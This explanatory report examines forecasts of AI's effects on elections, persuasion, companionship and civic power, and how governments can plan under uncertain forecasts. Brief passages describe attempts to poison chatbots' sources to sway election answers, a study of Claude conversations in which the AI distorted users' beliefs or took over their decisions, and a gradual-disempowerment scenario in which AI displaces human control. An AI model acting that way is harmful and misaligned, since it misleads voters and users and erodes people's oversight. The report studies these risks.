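People who forecast AI's effects on politics and civil society often have nothing as easy to count as the targets an air force hit. They study elections, public debate, trust in what people see and hear, personal relationships, and citizens' power over the state, few of which have an agreed measure. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* notes that nobody has an established framework for measuring the effects of foreign influence operations. Elections produce an official result, but prices, wars, scandals and the candidates themselves also affect it, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. Trust and civic power may change too slowly for anyone to notice within the few years that most forecasts cover.

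The 2024 elections are the best test so far, because many people made predictions about them and several groups later counted what happened.

### What experts predicted for 2024

In the autumn of 2023, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,490 experts from universities, business, government and civil society. They ranked false information as the most severe risk to the world over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and wars between states (World Economic Forum, *The Global Risks Report 2024*, 2024). *These are the biggest global risks we face in 2024 and beyond* (Heading, 2024) attributes much of the concern to fear that people would use AI to flood the world with false stories. *The Global Risks Report 2024* warned that disinformation might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments, and that the resulting unrest could range from violent protests to terrorism.

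Nobody can give this warning a Brier score, because the experts rated severity rather than probability and the report said only what "may" or "could" happen. Its most specific figure is that 53% of the experts included AI-generated misinformation when asked to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. That does not mean a 53% chance of a crisis, since an expert could choose a risk she thought unlikely if she thought most of the others were even less likely.

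Even a precise forecast could have been hard to judge. Suppose someone had predicted that a court would annul a national election in 2024 because of AI-generated content. In December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. Its ruling mentioned undisclosed use of AI in the campaign, but the intelligence files behind it mainly described coordinated accounts on TikTok. Fair-minded people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

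Daniel Kokotajlo worried about AI propaganda earlier than most. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI makes propaganda and censorship much more effective, and public debate becomes more conformist and more polarised. He has since conceded that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. This concession applies only to the 2021 essay, because *AI 2027* says little about propaganda up to mid-2026.

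Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted in 2023 that there would be no flood of effective AI misinformation. They argued that propagandists have always found it harder to get a false story in front of people who might believe it than to make one up, and that AI does little to help them reach those people.

### What the counts found

After the US election, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their prediction against 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by *WIRED* magazine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that 39 of them were not meant to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams.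 Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have produced the content for each deceptive use without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an actor or a video editor.

Cruder fakes were much more common than AI-generated ones. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. The two most prominent false stories of the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

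Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute reached similar conclusions. TechInformed reports that they found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023. They then identified 16 viral cases in Britain's general election and 11 in the European elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports far more cases in the American campaign, but still a moderate number. In January 2025, Stockwell told Parliament that the institute had no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). Most people who engaged with the fakes already agreed with their message.

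These findings are strong evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the elections of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own forecast, but the Turing researchers, who had made no such forecast, found much the same. Some of the warnings may have helped to prevent the predicted harm, since Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. But those restrictions can't explain why propagandists who had plenty of other AI tools mostly chose cruder methods.

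### What the counts could not detect

A list of known deepfakes leaves out any that nobody recognised, and those might be the most convincing. It is also likely to miss fakes that people share in private messages or use in small local elections. Stockwell thinks false content is more likely to change the result of a local election, because voters' opinions of the candidates are less fixed and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

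The counts also cannot detect a small effect on votes. About five million people voted in Georgia in the 2020 presidential election, and Joe Biden won the state by about 12,000 votes. If 6,000 of his voters had switched to his opponent, the result would have been roughly a tie. Those 6,000 are 0.12% of voters, too small a share to detect in a typical poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three percentage points. "No evidence of an effect" therefore rules out the upheaval that many people expected, but not an effect large enough to decide a very close state.

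Fear of deepfakes could also damage trust in ways that votes wouldn't show. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Some British voters became so suspicious that they accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his photograph looked edited, and he received online abuse. CTech describes a British survey in which only 5.7% of people said they had come across a political deepfake, but 94.3% were at least somewhat concerned about harmful deepfakes. Warnings about AI may therefore have damaged trust more widely than the deepfakes did. Testing that would require asking the same people about their trust in news over several years, not just counting deepfakes.

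Fakes can also do harm without changing any votes. Several female British politicians have described their distress at pornographic deepfakes of them, and Stockwell warns that such abuse may discourage women from standing for office. Counting misleading videos would not measure this effect.

### Persuasion in experiments

Chatbots that argue with voters may be more persuasive than fake videos. The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Compared with people who had not talked to a persuasive chatbot, a typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point agreement scale, and the most persuasive setup moved it by about 16. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making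 many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In later experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, the shifts were about 10 points.

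Those effects are large compared with those of political advertising, but there are good reasons they might not appear in an election. The researchers paid people to take part and pay attention, while a campaign has to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot. In a real campaign the other side also replies, and a person who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support still votes the same way.

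In the Georgia example, a campaign's chatbot would need to talk to 500,000 people, or one in ten voters, to gain 6,000 lasting switches. This assumes that 3% of the people it talks to switch sides and that 40% of those are still persuaded on election day: 6,000 ÷ (0.03 × 0.40) = 500,000. If the opposing campaign does this equally well, the effects cancel out.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) estimates, from experiments with 10,417 people, that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. At that price, the 15,000 initial switches in the example would cost around $1 million. But the paper concludes that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily, because few voters would choose to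 talk to a political chatbot.

The experiments and the counts are therefore consistent. The experiments measured the effect of a long conversation with a persuasive AI, and hardly any voters had such a conversation with a campaign's chatbot in 2024. For a forecaster who thinks AI might decide a state in 2028, the main question is how campaigns could get enough voters into these conversations.

### The 2026 midterms

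Campaigns used far more AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thinks its figure is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

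A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning made in 2024. Early evidence suggests that the warning was wrong again, at least about votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without the fakes.

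Republican campaigns made the great majority of the AI advertisements, according to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026). Republicans lost heavily, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result is weak evidence about whether the advertisements helped or hurt. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists AI's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions. Researchers could learn more by showing an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen districts and a conventional one in others.

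The warnings focused on fake videos, but voters have meanwhile started asking AI about elections. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Political groups on the left and right now study which sources chatbots rely on so they can influence the answers. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, found that people had tried to plant false information in chatbots' sources during elections in 2025.

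This makes the 2024 record a weaker guide to 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that propagandists lack an audience, but a chatbot that voters choose to consult already has one. In the same survey, only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information, which should limit its influence for now. A forecaster could track that percentage and ask the main chatbots the same questions about candidates every month to see whether their answers begin to favour one side.

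### AI companions

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day by 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040. The 2030 figure would be about 40 million people. The share would grow by about 20% a year until 2030 but only 7% a year afterwards.

The question counts adults who say they use AI for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship, so it could include someone who complains to ChatGPT about her boss every evening. Because the survey relies on what people will admit, the reported share could rise without any change in behaviour if using AI this way becomes less embarrassing. The 2030 figure also may not be comparable with the 6% if the two surveys word the question differently.

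This forecast covers only the deployment of AI companions. It doesn't predict whether they will make people lonelier or comfort people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without an AI companion, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence of harm. They used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them.

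Even a rate below one in 1,000 could affect many people, because so many use AI. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different users were leaving ratings. Users rated conversations with such cases higher than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people could make the problem worse. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next.

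### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their power over the institutions that govern them, even if no AI ever rebels. They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. People visibly influence these institutions by voting and shopping, but they also have influence because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars.

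If AI does people's work more cheaply, competition pushes firms to replace their staff and then to let AI make more of their decisions. Wages shrink as a share of income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. AI also produces more of what people watch and read, and provides more of their companionship. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies no longer needs a healthy, educated and cooperative population. If its police and soldiers are automated, it also no longer needs people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

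Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying against regulation. A government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

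The paper gives no dates or probabilities of its own, so it is closer to a scenario than a forecast. But it quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

### Objections

Tom Davidson, who also wrote about explosive growth, doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and their spending would still shape what AI produces. He finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies would lose control if their AI systems gave them honest advice. He thinks an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times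 more likely than well-behaved AI disempowering all humans. He also expects people to have time to respond, because the process is slow.

Kulveit replies that owning something is useful only while the state enforces property rights, and that people can keep formal power after losing actual control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much it collects or how the government spends it. The example also supports the opposing view, since English kings lost most of their power through civil war and revolution, not through gradual change that nobody noticed.

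This dispute matters less than it seems for most citizens, because a person without shares or political office would be disempowered on either account. Davidson accepts that states could lose their reason to care about people whose work they don't need, and that a small group of owners and officials could end up in control.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument, in which each loss of influence leads to another, leaves out resistance. He expects people to form movements, demand laws and perhaps fight over AI before it has replaced them, because people act on what they expect to happen, just as depositors withdraw their money from a bank they believe is failing. His objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed.

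The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it seems. Norway earns a lot from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gains a source of income other than its citizens' work. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example tests only part of the argument.

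The timing depends mostly on how soon AI replaces human work. Even in the rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey, economists expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. If they are right, states will still need their citizens for decades. If *AI 2027* is right, AI may be able to do all office work within a few years, and the argument becomes urgent.

### Signs to look for

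Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure human influence. The table adapts some of them and adds others, so that each step has something a forecaster could observe.

| Step | Observable sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Labour's share of US output, about 60% for over a century, falls below 50% | A few large firms gain the power to hold down wages |
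| Firms let AI decide | AI commits a growing share of company spending without a person's approval | Firms automate more routine purchases |
| AI dominates culture | AI makes most of the 1,000 most-watched videos each year | People simply prefer them |
| States need citizens less | Taxes on AI companies bring in more than taxes on wages and household spending | A government cuts income tax |
| States stop responding | New laws match majority opinion less often than before | Human lobbyists gain influence |
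| Citizens can't reverse it | Governments pass popular limits on AI but repeatedly fail to enforce them | Regulators lack staff or money |

No single sign would be conclusive, because each could have other causes. The order in which they appear would be more informative. If labour's share of income fell to 40% and new laws still followed public opinion ten years later, that would cast doubt on the central claim that governments serve people because they need people's work. If governments became less responsive while nearly everyone still had a job, AI's replacement of workers could not be the reason.

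## Making decisions with forecasts that may be wrong

Governments can't wait for experts to agree about AI, because they may disagree until the outcome is known. But a minister often needs to know only whether the probability of an outcome is high enough to justify acting, rather than its exact value.

### When disagreement matters

All the figures in this example are invented. A health ministry fears that criminals will use AI to shut down the country's hospitals within five years. Preparing the hospitals would cost $1 billion. An attack would cost $20 billion if they were unprepared and $10 billion if they were prepared. If the chance of an attack is p, the expected cost in billions is 20p without preparation and 1 + 10p with it. The two are equal when p is 10%, so preparing has the lower expected cost at any higher probability.

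| Chance of attack | Expected cost if unprepared | Expected cost if prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 15% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 12 | 7 |

If experts' estimates range from 15% to 60%, the ministry should prepare, because even the lowest estimate is high enough to justify it. If they range from 2% to 30%, the decision depends on which experts the ministry believes.

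In that second case, suppose the ministry trusts two experts equally, and one says 2% and the other 30%. Their average is 16%, so the ministry should prepare, at an expected cost of 2.6. If a study proved which expert was right, the ministry would prepare only if it was the one who said 30%. The expected cost would be 0.4 if the first expert was right and 4 if the second was, which averages 2.2, so the study is worth up to 0.4. If the experts had said 15% and 60%, the study would be worth nothing, because the ministry would prepare whatever the result.

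In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. If preparation prevented only a tenth of the loss instead of half, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. The ministry may therefore learn more by asking engineers how well the protection works than by surveying more experts about the danger. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether her actions would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the chance would differ under two policies.

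### Plans that work tolerably in every future

Sometimes people cannot agree on even a range of probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. For AI's effects on society, all three are unknown or disputed.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for planning when forecasts may be wrong. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Planners use a computer to test a proposed plan against a great many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with them and test it again. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied the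 method to the mix of munitions that armed forces should buy.

A small invented example shows the reasoning. A government compares three ways to prepare for the loss of office jobs, and estimates the total cost of each, including the harm to workers, in three futures:

| Plan | Few jobs lost | Many lost over ten years | Many lost within two years | Largest gap from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
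| Wait for losses to appear | 0 | 12 | 40 | 25 |
| Build a full retraining programme now | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Build a small programme that can expand | 3 | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The small programme isn't the cheapest in any of the three futures, but in each one it costs at most 4 more than the cheapest option. A government that wants to avoid a serious mistake would choose it.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether people should follow this kind of rule, which accepts a plan that is good enough across many futures. One difficulty is that the planners have to choose which futures to consider. If they left out the sudden loss of jobs, they would choose to wait, because waiting would cost at most 2 more than the best plan in any remaining future. They therefore have to judge whether a sudden loss is likely enough to include, which is the kind of judgement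 the method was meant to avoid.

A rough judgement may be enough, though. If the other two futures are equally likely, the small programme has a lower expected cost than waiting whenever the chance of sudden losses is above about 4.5%, so the government doesn't have to decide whether that chance is 10% or 40%.

### Keeping options open

A planner can also spend a little now so that it can act later. In the hospital example, the ministry might spend 0.2 on designs and trained staff, and a further 1 only if it sees signs of a coming attack. If the chance of an attack is 16% and the signs are perfectly reliable, the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.16 × (1 + 10) = 1.96, compared with 2.6 for preparing at once.

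*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to national strategy. It argues that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and on keeping as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy aims neither to win a race to AGI nor to slow AI down.

### RAND's recommendations

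The 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues makes eight recommendations. Three are about using forecasts: treating them as scenarios to prepare for, deciding in advance what evidence will prompt a reassessment, and linking each forecast to a choice. The other five would improve the forecasts through a wider range of methods, independent checks on influential models, continuous testing of AI by outsiders, faster monitoring, and better records inside AI companies of how much research AI is doing.

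The most practical advice is to match the timing of each policy to the evidence that matters for it:

| Policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When someone demonstrates a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale |
| Research, training and infrastructure | All the time | Stopping and restarting with each new forecast wastes money |
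| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure the effects and adjust |

A government can wait for evidence before it spends money on displaced workers (the last row), but it may need years to pass the laws and build the programmes, so Sarma and colleagues say this work has to start beforehand.

### Whether AI has met the triggers

A trigger is an observation that planners agree in advance will make them reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away. They caution against automatic "trip wires", because people argue about what each milestone means, and AI has already passed many without a dramatic change in policy.

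AI is close to the first trigger on METR's tests but has not met it. If the growth Faisal describes continues, the best models will go from one-week to two-week tasks around March 2027, but with only a 50% success rate.

AI does much worse on real work than its test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from test scores that the best model in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The equivalent figure for work inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When he matched the models being compared, the gap was still 33-fold. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. Results also vary with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the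 software that runs its models.

The second trigger is too vague to check, because nobody has said how to measure a share of research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI may well have passed 50% by lines of code. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so AI has not passed 50% if the share includes those decisions.

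Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a more precise trigger. It requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research to be a plausible cause of the speedup.

Even this rule led to an argument. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the report called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning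 threshold. In November, the company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

The measurements are too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above two. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A better trigger would specify who measures the figure and how sure they have to be. For example, a company could promise to act once an outside evaluator sees at least a 25% chance that the true figure is above two.

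Neither of RAND's triggers has clearly been met, but a planner who assumes that AGI is decades away should already be reconsidering that assumption. One could be met within months, as measured by METR's tests, and the evidence from Anthropic is directly relevant to the concern behind the other.

### If the warning comes too late

The most serious objection to triggers is that AI may change faster than anyone can respond. Even professional evaluators can be surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company can also watch for the wrong event. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

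For the hospital ministry, waiting has a lower expected cost than preparing at once only if the warning comes in time in more than about 56% of cases. If the warning came too late half the time, the expected cost of waiting would be 0.2 + 0.16 × (0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 20) = 2.68, slightly more than that of preparing at once.

A partial remedy is to set the trigger earlier by the time the response takes. Suppose a government needs 18 months to write and pass a law, and wants it in force when AI can do two-week projects, or 80 hours of work. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The government should therefore start when AI can do tasks of 80 ÷ 32 = 2.5 hours, which the best models could already do in 2025. If a response takes longer to build than the warning is likely to last, work on it has to start without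 a trigger.

### Money, liberty and arms races

Preparing for everything is expensive and has other drawbacks that are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct open-source software and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Surveillance and emergency powers also take away freedoms, a loss that doesn't appear in a budget. If the hospital plan involved monitoring staff messages, and the public valued that loss of privacy at 2, the total cost of preparing would be 3 and the threshold for doing so would rise to 30%. Experts whose estimates ranged from 15% to 60% would then disagree about whether to prepare.

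The calculation is also easy to abuse. Someone who puts the loss at 20,000 instead of 20 can justify preparing for a 0.01% chance. The best protection is to start with measures that would be useful anyway, such as hiring officials who can test AI systems, and to demand stronger evidence for measures that restrict people. A law that expires unless parliament renews it limits the damage if the forecast was wrong.

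Planning for the worst case can also bring it about. Suppose a defence ministry uses the same figures for a rival's attack with AI weapons, and thinks the chance is 15%. Preparing seems worthwhile because it lowers the expected loss from 3 to 2.5. But if the rival sees the preparations, fears an attack and arms itself, the chance may rise. At 20%, the expected loss is back to 3, and at 30% it is 4, which is worse than if the ministry had not prepared and the chance had stayed at 15%.

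This is a good argument against some preparations but not all. A large fleet of autonomous bombers threatens a rival, but backup power stations and secure hospital computers do not. Missile defences fall in between, because a rival may fear that they would let their owner attack safely. A ministry should therefore ask forecasters how its rival would react to each plan, and use scenario exercises to look for reactions it has missed.

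### Questions to ask of a published forecast

A reader can answer each of these from the forecast's own text:

- Does it name a date and an event that a stranger could check?
- Is the event a capability, a deployment or an effect on society?
- Does it give a probability or a range, or does it only say that something "could" happen?
- Does it say how often similar things have happened before?
- Does it name the people who would have to cooperate, and those who might resist?
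- If it comes from a survey, does it give the exact question and say who answered?
- Does it say what the author, or whoever paid for the work, stands to gain?
- Does it list the author's earlier forecasts, including the wrong ones?
- Does it say what evidence would change the author's mind, and by when?

If the answer to the first question is no, the text may still be useful as a scenario, but nobody should use its numbers in a budget. A missing base rate or list of opponents is easier to fix, because readers can look for one themselves.

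### Recording and revising your own forecasts

1. Write down the question, its resolution criteria, today's date and your probability or range.
2. Add two or three sentences of reasons, and the decision that depends on the answer. If you know the threshold for that decision, write it down too.
3. List the observations that would make you raise or lower the number, and set a date to look for them. Every three months is reasonable for AI's capabilities, and once a year for most national statistics.
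4. When you change your mind, add a new entry with its own date and leave the old one as it was.
5. When the answer is known, work out your Brier score and compare it with the score you would have got from the base rate alone.

How far a forecast should move in response to news depends on how much more likely the news would be if the event were coming than if it were not. For example, if you give an event a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then see a sign that is three times as likely if the event is coming, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the threshold for acting is 30%, the new forecast justifies acting. If the threshold is 10%, the decision stays the same because 20% was already above it.

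Cotra followed much of this routine with her time-horizon forecast. Because she had published her January numbers, anyone could see how much she had changed her forecast by March.
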